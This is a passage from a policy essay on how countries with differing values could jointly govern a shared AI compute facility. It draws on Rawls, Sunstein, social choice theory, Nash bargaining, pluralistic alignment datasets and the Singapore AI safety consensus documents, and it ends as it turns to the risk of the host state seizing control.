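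3. States that disagree deeply about values will either deadlock over these decisions or break the agreement when they lose.

If all three steps are right, only countries with similar values should share a facility. A milder version of this view is common among Western policy researchers. The American think tank Brookings (2021) argued that cooperation based on agreed democratic principles would help build trust. It also admitted that even the participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI, the talks behind its recommendations, still had differences.

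### Where the argument is weak

Joint control requires fewer joint decisions than the argument assumes. Countries can own a machine together and use it separately. LUMI's owners divide its computing time, so Finland doesn't need Switzerland's approval to run a climate model. But members of an AI facility would still have to make some decisions together. If they train one base model, they have to agree on its data. If one member uses the shared chips to break into a foreign ministry's computers, the victim may hold the others responsible too.

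The remaining decisions rest on values, but differences in members' values matter only when they are large enough to change the outcome. Suppose two invented countries, Arvania and Belmora, must decide whether to halt a training run that might produce a model useful to terrorists. Arvania thinks a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as finishing the run would be good, so it wants to stop if the chance of disaster is above about 0.1%. Belmora puts the ratio at 100, so it would stop above about 1%. If inspectors estimate the risk at 3%, both vote to stop, and if they estimate it at 0.05%, both vote to continue. The two countries' values differ by a factor of ten, yet they disagree only when the estimate falls between 0.1% and 1%. They would probably argue at least as much about the estimate as about their values.

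The eradication of smallpox is a counterexample to the last step, that deep disagreement leads to deadlock or defection. The Soviet Union proposed the effort to the World Health Organization in 1958 and later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States supplied money and specialists, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The two governments disagreed about property, religion and elections, but both wanted to be rid of smallpox. Soviet laboratories were meanwhile secretly turning the virus into a weapon, so the shared goal didn't stop one party from cheating elsewhere.

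Shared values also do not guarantee good behaviour. Britain and Iceland were both democracies and NATO members when their ships rammed each other over fishing rights in the 1970s.

Defenders of the argument could answer that smallpox eradication had a single aim and a clear end point, whereas countries sharing an AI facility would have to make new decisions every month. This is a good reply, and it suggests that countries with different values should share control over only a short, fixed list of decisions and leave the rest to each member.

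### Three ways to agree without agreeing on everything

The philosopher John Rawls used the idea of an overlapping consensus, most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993), to explain how citizens with different religions could support the same constitution, each for their own moral reasons. Similarly, a Catholic government might support a ban on AI-designed plagues because life is sacred, a secular one because people have rights, and a Confucian one because rulers must protect their subjects. Since each government thinks the ban is right, it should keep to it even when it would gain from breaking it. Ferrara points out in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* that Rawls meant this as an ideal to aim for or a standard to judge by, not as a description of existing societies.

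A modus vivendi is a truce that the parties keep because breaking it would currently leave them worse off. Rawls compared it to a treaty between two hostile states. The states would be wise to write terms that neither gains by violating, but each remains ready to harm the other in pursuit of its own aims if circumstances change. The parties need a shared interest in avoiding conflict, but they don't need to share any values.

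The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people can settle on rules through an incompletely theorised agreement, in which they accept a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on any deeper principle. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some supporters believe that people have obligations to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine, but they can all vote for the same law. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that people who get stuck on an abstract question should move to a more specific one.

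Diplomats often do the reverse and agree on an abstract phrase without agreeing on what it requires. Sunstein counts this as another type of incompletely theorised agreement. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and legislators tell an agency to make "reasonable" rules because they can't agree on the rules themselves. If a treaty said only that the shared AI must be "safe" and "human-centred", the managers or the largest member would decide what those words meant. A rule that stops any training run whose model can give working instructions for making nerve gas would leave them much less room for interpretation.

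Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who belong to one legal system and have to decide the cases before them. A state can leave the arrangement, so members need a reason to keep even a very specific rule. That reason could be each member's own moral convictions, as in an overlapping consensus, or its self-interest, as in a modus vivendi.

### Rawls's test for equal standing

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asked which non-liberal societies liberal ones should treat as equals. The book argues for limited state sovereignty, universal basic human rights and an international duty of assistance, as Bernstein (2011), in *Law of Peoples*, summarises it. Rawls thought that liberal societies should accept "decent" ones as full members of international society. A decent society doesn't need competitive elections, but it must meet these conditions:

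- it has no aggressive aims and pursues its goals through diplomacy and trade;
- its laws protect basic human rights, including life, personal property, freedom from slavery, and enough liberty of conscience for minority religions to practise;
- its laws create real moral duties, rather than being mere orders backed by force;
- its judges and officials sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves the common good;
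- its government consults the groups that make up society and gives dissenters a proper answer.

Rawls imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that meets his standard for a decent society. His main reason for accepting such countries was mutual respect. He expected contempt from liberal countries to cause resentment, and thought a decent society was more likely to reform if others respected it.

Audard (2006) describes in *Peace or Justice?* how critics have attacked the test from both sides. Charles Beitz, Thomas Pogge and others find it too lenient. Rawls separated how a society treats outsiders from how it treats its own members. These critics think the two are connected and that his conditions excuse too many restrictions on human rights. In a shared data centre, a decent government that barred religious minorities from public office could use its computing time to help enforce the ban,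 on chips the other members had helped to buy.

John Gray and Barry Hindess think the test demands too much of other cultures. As Audard describes their view, Rawls applies a liberal idea of justice to the whole world, which amounts to cultural imperialism. Tan (2024) similarly objects that Rawls puts liberal peoples at the core and everyone else in an inferior position. Part of the complaint is that liberal countries set a test that only other countries have to pass.

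As an entry rule for a shared facility, the test would exclude Russia, which fails the condition on aggression. It would probably also exclude China on human rights, since the UN's human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity, which Beijing denies. The United States would presumably pass, although Rawls himself complained that it had helped to overturn democracies in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. Excluding China would be a problem because a project to slow the AI race needs it more than any other country except the United States.

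However, Rawls was asking who deserves equal respect, not whom a government may make a deal with. Democracies signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union without endorsing how it treated its citizens. His test makes more sense for members who will vote on how to use a model than for a country whose chips need inspecting. Even societies that pass might agree on less than Rawls hoped. In a review that Audard quotes, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann said that Rawls's international consensus was really a modus vivendi between very different models of society.

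### Fair rules for AI

Writers on AI have taken up the same ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people with widely varying moral beliefs would endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) develops one version of this, a "global overlapping consensus" on principles for AI. It adds that such a consensus has value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion, partly because the people affected have a right to be heard and partly because nobody has a monopoly on the truth.

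This requires less agreement, since members no longer have to settle whose morality is correct. But they still need some common idea of what is fair, and a government may refuse a principle that its citizens would endorse, such as one allowing criticism of officials.

Governments may also overestimate how far apart they are. In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Cambridge and Beijing argued that mistrust over AI comes more from misunderstanding between cultures, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people usually suppose. They added that countries can sometimes settle practical issues while disagreeing about abstract values. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on threats to humanity, says in its summary of their paper that talk of an AI race often goes together with a belief that differences in values can't be resolved, and that both threaten cooperation. Gabbott later noted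 in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the paper called global agreement achievable as well as urgent, but that few people outside universities paid attention.

Such misunderstandings do happen. Western newspapers, for example, often described China's social credit system as giving every citizen a single score, which it doesn't. The survey evidence also fits the argument, because values differ most on a few subjects. But the argument dates from before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. American officials imposed those controls because they feared what the Chinese army might do with the chips, and better translation wouldn't remove that fear.

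*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examined what governments outside the usual Western forums write about AI, using 327 documents issued from 2015 to 2024 by the African Union, the G20, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). All four had the same ten priorities, including education, work, gender equality and climate. To prevent biased AI, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, ASEAN wants safeguards before release, the African Union wants to close underlying social gaps, and the G20 calls for more varied training data. The paper calls such policies functionally equivalent, and concludes that countries should start from a shared problem and what a rule has to achieve, rather than from principles or identical laws.

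APEC is an encouraging example for a shared facility because its members include the United States, China, Russia and Taiwan. But its commitments aren't binding, and countries can easily agree that education matters. The study compares the promises in the documents and doesn't assess whether the policies worked.

Data was the hardest subject. APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely, while the African Union and ASEAN put more weight on local control. Turobov and colleagues accept that nobody can merge these approaches into one policy, but still call them equivalent because each suits the members that chose it. That use of "equivalent" is too loose, because a shared facility needs one rule on whether medical records from Nairobi may leave Kenya for a training run.

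### What Chinese and Western scientists accepted in Singapore

The clearest recent agreement between Chinese and Western AI experts is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025. The document lists contributors from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They contributed as individuals, so it does not commit their employers or governments.

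The contributors accepted a research agenda with three parts: measuring the risks of AI systems, building systems that do what their designers specify, and monitoring them and intervening after release. They also identified "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing what they know. These include thresholds for unacceptable risk, standards for managing risk and some verification methods. Song and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards.

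The document leaves out AI policy. It doesn't limit training runs, set up inspections or settle who may use a model for what. Its glossary defines alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", but doesn't specify whose intentions count. That omission probably made agreement easier, because a free-speech lawyer in California and a censor in Beijing could both use a better method for making a model follow its specification.

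Experts from 13 countries met again in May 2026, this time with contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what a shared facility would need. Its priorities include shared incident reports, clear red lines for losing control of AI, and hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their promises without revealing secrets. A companion report on AI agents adds "interruptibility", the ability to stop a running system. But Bengio and colleagues describe the consensus as "not a policy document".

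These meetings are good evidence that political differences needn't prevent technical agreement, but weak evidence about governments, because people who attend a safety conference already care about safety and gave up nothing by accepting the text.

### Which decisions need shared values?

The table sorts a shared facility's main decisions by the agreement they seem to require.

| Decision | What members have to settle | Agreement needed |
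|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Who may enter and how to vet staff | A common interest in preventing theft |
| Incident reports | Which failures count and how soon to report them | A specific rule |
| Halting a dangerous run | Warning signs and who can press stop | A specific rule and roughly similar tolerance for risk |
| Dividing computing time | Percentages | A bargain |
| Political speech | What the model says about rulers and dissidents | Shared values, or separate versions |
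| Surveillance | Whom members may watch with the facility's help | Shared values, or a precise ban |
| Military use | Whether any member's armed forces may use it | A close alliance, or a ban that members can check |

Rivals could agree on the first four rows. None of them wants a criminal gang to steal the weights, though it is harder to agree on guards when the most likely thief is another member. Incident reports need a definition of an incident, which the US and China still hadn't published when they agreed to set up a reporting channel. Computing time is the easiest to settle because members only have to agree on a number. Arvania and Cortia can agree that Cortia gets 15% even if Arvania considers it aid and Cortia considers it justice.

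Surveillance is harder than speech to govern separately in each country. The French government might tolerate a Chinese version of a model that avoids discussing Tiananmen in China. It would be much less likely to accept China using the shared chips to search photographs for protesters, some of them exiles in Paris. A general ban on "mass surveillance" would fail because governments call their own surveillance lawful policing. Members might get further with narrow rules, such as no face recognition on crowds and no tracking of people in another member's territory.

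Even close allies with similar values can disagree seriously about military use. New Zealand banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in the 1980s, and the United States responded by suspending its promise to defend the country. Both countries are on Forethought's list of founding members.

### If power matters more than values

Realist scholars of international relations would say that this discussion overrates values. In their view, states put security and power first because no higher authority protects them. An essay in The New York Review of Books sums up realism as putting the balance of power before the quest for justice. The American supply-chain coalition fits this view, since it admitted Gulf monarchies and left out Canada.

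But values affect what governments fear. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons were less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones. Rawls pointed out that firmly established liberal democracies hadn't fought one another since 1800, though that record depends on which countries count as firmly established. Shared values may therefore make members less suspicious of one another, even if they don't determine how members vote.

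If the realists are right, a modus vivendi is the best that rivals can hope for, and it doesn't require shared values. Its weakness is that it depends on the balance of power. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let each German prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism. The peace lasted for decades, but the parties never accepted each other's faith. As Calvinism spread and the rival camps armed themselves, it broke down, and the Thirty Years' War began in 1618.

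AI could upset a balance much faster. Suppose that membership of a shared facility is worth 10 a year to Belmora, which values each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's. The agreement is then worth 100 in total. Seizing the chips and weights would bring Belmora a single gain of 60 and nothing afterwards, so it should stay in. Now suppose there is a 10% chance each year that another member pulls far ahead and tears up the agreement. The agreement is then worth only about 53 to Belmora, so it should seize the facility immediately, although nobody has pulled ahead yet.

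The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that promises don't solve this problem because a rising state can't credibly commit not to use its strength later.

*Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* uses formal models of democracy to dispute Rawls's claim that agreements based on self-interest become unstable when power shifts. In a model by Adam Przeworski, parties accept electoral defeat because they expect another chance to win. A state that expected to fall permanently behind in AI would not have this reason to keep to an agreement.

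Rawls hoped that states which kept their agreements would gradually come to trust one another and value the rules for their own sake, much as Europeans came to accept religious toleration. That acceptance took generations, but an AI chip lasts about four years. Rivals who built a facility together would do better to make it hard to seize, and so reduce Belmora's 60, than to rely on trust developing in time.

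## Can one AI system serve members whose values differ?

Even if no member can seize a shared facility, the members still have to decide what its model will do when they want different things. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers can't leave this to an AI that studies everyone's views and looks for a compromise, because a society has many possible combined views rather than one. Which of them the AI ends up with depends on whose values count, how the designers measure those values, and how they combine them. Somebody has to settle all three before the AI starts learning.

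### Who counts, and how to ask them

An AI that serves people with different values needs a rule for whose values count. Elections leave out children, although about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Future generations can't vote either, and an AI that consulted only people alive today might use up resources that later generations will need. In a shared facility, governments would probably speak for all their citizens, including dissidents. Asking the AI to work out who should count would not solve the problem, because the software would still need a way to decide.

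Measuring values is hard because people contradict themselves. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her views on how people should drive would save energy. Gabriel similarly distinguishes AI that follows people's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, actual choices, ideal choices, interests or values. Studies of how people value the future have put their yearly discount rates anywhere from −6% (preferring later gains to earlier ones) to infinity (ignoring the future completely), though much of that range seems to come from differences in method.

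Sources for identifying a country's values include an official statement, a survey of citizens and a record of what citizens ask a chatbot. These sources can conflict, as they did in Germany over whether driverless cars should favour the young.

The designers then have to combine the members' answers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, and a vocal minority of Twitter users soon taught it to be obscene. A shared model that learned from user ratings would have a milder form of this problem, because the member with the most active users would have the most influence. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik note in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's views implicitly. A developer may therefore adopt a voting rule without noticing.

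Members could also manipulate the count. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of Seth Baum's later work, warns that people could even change the population through fertility policy or genocide, though a government would more likely start with fake accounts.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very advanced AI should look past people's present views and do what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wished to be, and had grown up together for longer. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box B follows his volition, although he asked for box A.

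The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed, or "cohered". A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this differs from a majority vote. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would stop and ask for help, or shut down. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, predicts that such an AI would protect people from being turned into paperclips but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

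This method could appeal to rivals because they could agree to use it even if they expect different results. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the same experiment. I doubt that governments would agree so readily, because a ruling party has good reason to refuse if it suspects that better-informed citizens would want a different government.

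The method also depends on whom it includes. Yudkowsky wanted to include all humankind, but acknowledged that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He also accepted that if 80% of people formed one coherent group, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, and he chose not to rule this out. Arbital defends counting everyone now alive as simple and fair, but commenters on its page suggest weighting people by their current influence, or including everyone who has ever lived, or future generations. One objection there is that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project needs. The American government would presumably object too, just as it would to votes weighted by population.

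Arbital addresses a different worry, that most people might turn out to be selfish, by proposing that contributors approve or reject the final result but not edit it. In a shared data centre, the contributors would be the states that paid, so this would give investors a veto.

Nobody knows how to build an AI system that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his essay on this idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Arbital says the idea is unsuitable for a first attempt at advanced AI. Members of a shared facility would therefore have to work with what governments and citizens want now.

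### Adding up what three members want

Economists describe how much someone wants an outcome with a number called utility. The simplest way to combine several members' wishes is a weighted sum:

total = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

The facility multiplies each member's utility from a policy (u₁ for the first member) by that member's weight (w₁), and adopts the policy with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave this method its best-known defence in the 1950s.

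Suppose three invented countries, X, Y and Z, have to choose one of these policies for their shared model:

- A: strict control of political content everywhere;
- B: open political speech everywhere;
- C: common safety rules, with a local version for each country on other subjects.

Country X wants strict control, Country Y wants open speech, and Country Z has no strong preference. A fourth country, W, may join later. The table shows how much each country values each policy and what it would get without a deal.

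| | A | B | C | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Z | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| W | 10 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total for X, Y and Z, equal weights | 14 | 15 | **19** | 6 |
| Total if Y has 60% and X and Z have 20% each | 2.8 | **7.0** | 6.6 | 2 |
| Total once W joins, equal weights | **24** | 15 | 22 | 8 |

With equal weights, the three founders choose C. If Y has paid for most of the chips and gets 60% of the weight, they choose B. X then gets 0, so it would have done better not to join.

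If W joins and all four members have equal weights, they choose A, although none of the founders has changed its mind. Y then gets nothing from a facility it helped to build. Y could foresee this, so it would have good reason to oppose W's application even if W offered cheap electricity and excellent engineers. An admission rule that covers only money and chips wouldn't stop founders from asking how an applicant would vote.

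Whether W changes the result depends on its weight. With half a founder's weight, the totals would be 19 for A and 20.5 for C, so C, the compromise, would still win. W would change the result only with more than about 71% of a founder's weight. Founders could therefore admit W as a junior member and keep C, though W might find that insulting. They could also write the policy on political content into the treaty before anyone else joined.

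### Starting from no deal

Choosing a policy by a weighted sum can leave a member worse off than it would be outside the group. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, prevents this. The parties consider only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than having no deal, and choose the one with the largest product of their gains over no deal.

Y does not prefer policy A to no deal, and X does not prefer B to no deal. All three founders prefer C to no deal, with gains of 4, 5 and 4, whose product is 80. When W joins, it gains 1 under C and nobody else's gain changes, so C is still the only one of the three policies that every member prefers to no deal.

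W might still get something from Nash's rule, because Nash also let the parties agree on a lottery between outcomes. For the three founders, the best choice is still C with certainty. Once W joins, the largest product comes from a lottery with about a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. Y's expected utility falls from 7 to 4.9, but Y still does better than with no deal. Governments wouldn't draw lots over censorship, but they could get roughly the same result by applying strict control to some subjects and allowing local versions on the rest.

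Nash's rule favours the country that can most easily do without an agreement. A country with plenty of its own chips gains less from joining, so the others have to offer it more. This is realistic, but Cortia's inspectors would probably not consider it fair.

The treaty also needs a default for when talks fail, and a bad one could be dangerous. A note added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with showing this for a default in which a random participant becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of participants want an outcome that is 100 times as bad for everyone else as a good outcome would be good. A 1% chance that one of them takes charge is enough to cancel the benefit of the other 99%, so the others would give up almost anything to avoid the default. A shared facility shouldn't let a randomly chosen member write the rules if negotiations break down, and keeping the model unreleased is a much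 safer default.

### Numbers that members can inflate

Utilities have no natural unit. If Y reported its wishes on a scale from 0 to 30 instead of 0 to 10, its scores would be 0, 30 and 21. The founders' totals would then be 14 for A, 35 for B and 33 for C, and B would win although Y's preferences had not changed. Requiring everyone to use the same scale would only hide the problem, since an issue may decide one country's survival and mildly interest another. Nash's rule avoids the problem because tripling all of Y's numbers, including its value for no deal, triples every product and leaves their order unchanged.

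Baum notes that people often hold "sacred" values they refuse to trade for anything else. If two governments both treat ownership of the same islands as beyond price, a weighted sum of their values can't be calculated, because it would add positive infinity to negative infinity. The designers can cap both values, but that misrepresents both governments.

Members also have reasons to lie. Y values B at 10 and C at 7. If it claims that C is worth only 2, the total for C falls to 14 and B wins with 15, so Y gains by lying. X can't gain by understating C's value. If it claims that C is worth nothing, B wins again and X gets 0. Once W has joined, Y would do better to overstate C's value. Rating C at 10 gives it a total of 25, which beats A. To know which lie would help, a government would need good intelligence on what the others were about to report.

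Under Nash's rule, a member can gain by lying about what it would get without a deal. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a party may exaggerate its alternatives to win a better offer. But if Y claims it could get 8 on its own, none of the three policies satisfies everyone, so the talks collapse and each member gets 2.

### Votes that go round in a circle

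Members could avoid this trouble with numbers by ranking their options and voting, but rankings have their own problem. Suppose members are writing a model specification and must decide which principle comes first when free speech, privacy and public order conflict. Arvania, Belmora and Cortia, the three invented countries from earlier, rank them as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
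| Arvania | Free speech | Privacy | Public order |
| Belmora | Privacy | Public order | Free speech |
| Cortia | Public order | Free speech | Privacy |

Two of the three countries put free speech above privacy, two put privacy above public order, and two put public order above free speech. If the specification followed all three votes, its ranking would be circular, and the model would have no consistent instruction when all three principles were at stake. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

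Holding only two votes produces a result, but the chair decides that result by choosing which vote comes first. If members first choose between speech and privacy, speech wins and then loses to public order. If they first choose between privacy and public order, privacy wins and then loses to speech.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't a quirk of majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and members may rank them in any order. No rule that always turns their rankings into one consistent group ranking can meet all three of these conditions:

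- if every member prefers one option to another, the group does too;
- how the group ranks two options depends only on how members rank those two;
- no single member always gets its way.

A points system, for instance, avoids circular rankings but breaks the second condition, because a member can change whether the group ranks speech above privacy by moving public order up or down its own list.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but a rule can still work for some sets. In the example with X, Y and Z, the policies run from strict (A) through mixed (C) to open (B), and each founder likes a policy less the further it is from its favourite. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting doesn't produce circles in such cases. Here C beats both A and B by two votes to one. Members would therefore do better to vote on one scale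 at a time than on packages that mix several subjects. One such scale is how strict the model should be about insults to officials.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if members report how strongly they feel as well as their rankings, but then there is again no common unit for comparing members' answers, and members may again lie.

### More weight for whoever predicts better

Members can disagree about facts as well as values. Critch, an American AI researcher, considered two parties, such as two nations, that build one machine to act for both. He looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. If the parties have the same beliefs, any such policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with fixed weights. If their beliefs differ, fixed weights generally don't produce a Pareto optimal policy.

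He illustrates this with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An even split would give each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. A robot that puts fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's values can't carry out the bet, because the bet requires the robot to change its priorities when it sees the colour.

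More generally, the machine has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It also has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to whatever the machine then observes. Suppose Arvania and Belmora start with equal weights. Arvania thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the next model will fail a safety test, while Belmora puts it at 0.3. If the model fails, the new weights are in the ratio

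0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 : 0.15,

which is 0.75 for Arvania and 0.25 for Belmora. If it passes, Arvania's weight drops to 0.125 and Belmora's rises to 0.875. Judging by its own beliefs, each country expects to end up with an average of about 0.69. This is why both might sign.

Belmora seems less likely to accept the result. Because its government misjudged one safety test, the model gives less weight to what Belmorans think about religion or free speech. The government may only have been unlucky, since events with a 30% chance happen quite often. After a second surprise of the same kind, Belmora's weight would fall to 0.1, and it would have little reason to stay. Critch himself calls the effect "a little counterintuitive".

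The result also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already learned what it can from that, but governments keep their best evidence secret. A member might even arrange the event it had predicted. The result doesn't determine the starting weights either. A machine that served only Arvania would also be Pareto optimal, so the members would still have to bargain over them.

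States might accept a narrower version in which members stake a little computing time on their forecasts but keep their votes. Several African governments already make a similar bet when they buy insurance that pays out after a drought. Members could also reduce the need for such bets by giving everyone the same inspectors' reports. If their beliefs converged, fixed weights would be enough again.

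### One model, several sets of answers

In practice, researchers work on pluralistic alignment, which means building AI that reflects a range of human values instead of a single average. They rarely try to calculate one policy for everyone. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralistic alignment. A model asked whether employers should be allowed to read staff messages could set out all the reasonable positions, answer from a viewpoint that the user or operator has chosen, or give each answer as often as people in a particular population would.

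Policy C relies on the second form. Goldstein and Salib's American and Chinese versions of one base model would apply it to two members. A government that objects to some positions appearing at all wouldn't be satisfied by a system that gives all the reasonable ones, even though that sounds more neutral. Matching a population's answers makes sense for questions of opinion but not for questions of fact.

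Local versions need data on what people in each country want, and this is still scarce. Developers usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. If both answers reflect the same values, the choice reveals very little. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a simple remedy, prompting the model for answers that differ from one another. The dataset built this way, Community Alignment, covers five countries and languages, while almost all earlier ones were only in English. If WAICO's 38 founders shared a facility, the dataset would cover at most five of them.

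Another dataset, PRISM, has detailed profiles of participants from many countries, according to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM for being heavily Western and lacking variety in values, and offers a new global dataset with about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has more rows for both countries, about 54,000 for India and 33,000 for Brazil, even after *PLURAL* removed the prompts that participants hadn't written themselves.

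Researchers can use such data to train an adaptor for each country. An adaptor is a set of extra weights that changes how a shared base model behaves, and it is small enough that C looks affordable. But training an adaptor to change political answers could weaken safety rules by accident, as any further training can. Members would have to test every local version, including the host's, against the common rules.

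Members would also argue over which rules are common to all of them. Y might treat instructions for getting round internet filters as ordinary free speech, while X might call them a security threat. The treaty would therefore need to list the common rules.

A larger test set, GlobalOpinionQA, draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. The version in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has 2,088 questions and 28,763 country-question pairs, or about 14 countries per question. For each pair, researchers compare the model's predicted spread of answers with the real one. A model with a good score can predict what Indians think about religion, but that doesn't mean Indians want a chatbot to repeat those opinions, just as many people would rather have a doctor who knows more about vaccines than their neighbours do.

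National labels are also crude because people within a country disagree so much. Some newer resources in the 2026 survey use finer groups. One dataset divides Americans into four groups by party and religious practice, and another combines several personal characteristics instead of using nationality alone. Finer groups would probably serve citizens better, but they would cause trouble among governments. For example, the Indian government might question who had decided that the Indian version should answer Tamil users differently from Hindi speakers.

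### Who interprets the rules?

The common rules would go into a model specification, which the public can help write. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI model and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a small model on the resulting rules. It performed about as well as a model trained on the company's own rules and showed less social bias. In 2025 OpenAI compared its specification with the views of more than 1,000 people in several countries and changed some of it, but the company still decided which suggestions to accept. In a shared facility, member countries would have to agree on who made that decision.

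*Beyond Preferences* (2026) offers criteria for judging such documents. It takes clarity, generality and coherence from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and fairness and consensus from John Rawls. It adds that the rules should be feasible and remain stable. These criteria are sensible, but clarity and consensus conflict among states because states agree more easily to vague wording.

Even clear rules leave room for judgement. Suppose the specification requires a model to respect privacy and to help expose corruption, and a journalist asks it to list a minister's houses. The people who rate answers during training will have to choose between the two principles, and raters in Arvania may choose differently from raters in Belmora. A member that didn't get the wording it wanted in the specification could therefore still get the behaviour it wanted by supplying most of the raters. *AI Alignment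 at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom to choose "alignment discretion" and proposes ways to measure it. It also warns of "alignment-washing", in which a process gives a false impression that the developers have followed their principles.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, connects this with findings that the principles conflict, or don't favour either answer, in a substantial part of the data that developers use. He argues that many of these judgements appear only in a model's answers once people are using it, so an audit based on a fixed collection of texts can miss them. Inspectors of a shared facility should therefore test each national version in its own language, with questions like the ones its users ask.

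A more ambitious approach is to ask what would justify the rules to the people who live with them. Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling do this in *A Matter of Principle?*, a paper described by AI-Humanity. They object to two common goals for AI, following its users' intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives enough guidance when an AI system affects several parties. They also think the usual justifications for these goals are of the wrong kind. They argue that AI should instead follow principles that come out of fair processes, according to the University of Oxford's abstract (2025). These principles could vary with context and would have to meet a standard of public justification.

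In the example of the invented countries, this would give X a reason to accept C even though it prefers A, because X could see that the others had heard its case and followed a procedure that didn't favour Y. Like Rawls's overlapping consensus, this is more than a truce, because X has to see the process as fair. But states also disagree about which processes are fair. Luxembourg would think one vote per country is fair, for example, while India would find it absurd to have the same say as a country with so few people.

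Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises their case against crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and written constitutions as ways to align AI. They argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods gives us good enough reason to think an AI's controversial answers are right, or makes those answers politically legitimate. If they are right, there is a stronger case for a short list of common rules, with controversial questions left to each country's institutions. But in a country like Belarus, those institutions don't represent the public either, so leaving the questions to them doesn't solve the problem. It also doesn't help with a decision that affects everyone, such as whether to release the weights.

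Members will still disagree about particular answers under C, so they need someone to rule on these disputes. They could appoint a panel from several countries, publish its decisions, and require later versions of the model to follow them, much as courts build up case law. The panel would have to work quickly, because a popular model could give the disputed answer to a million people before the first hearing.

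## What would stop one member from taking control?

Members of a shared facility can argue about a model's answers only while they all have access to the model. The host state could quickly end that access for the others. Its police can enter the building, its grid operator can cut the power, and its courts can order the staff to hand over passwords. A treaty can forbid all of this, but the other members have no police on the site to enforce it.

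### The host-state problem

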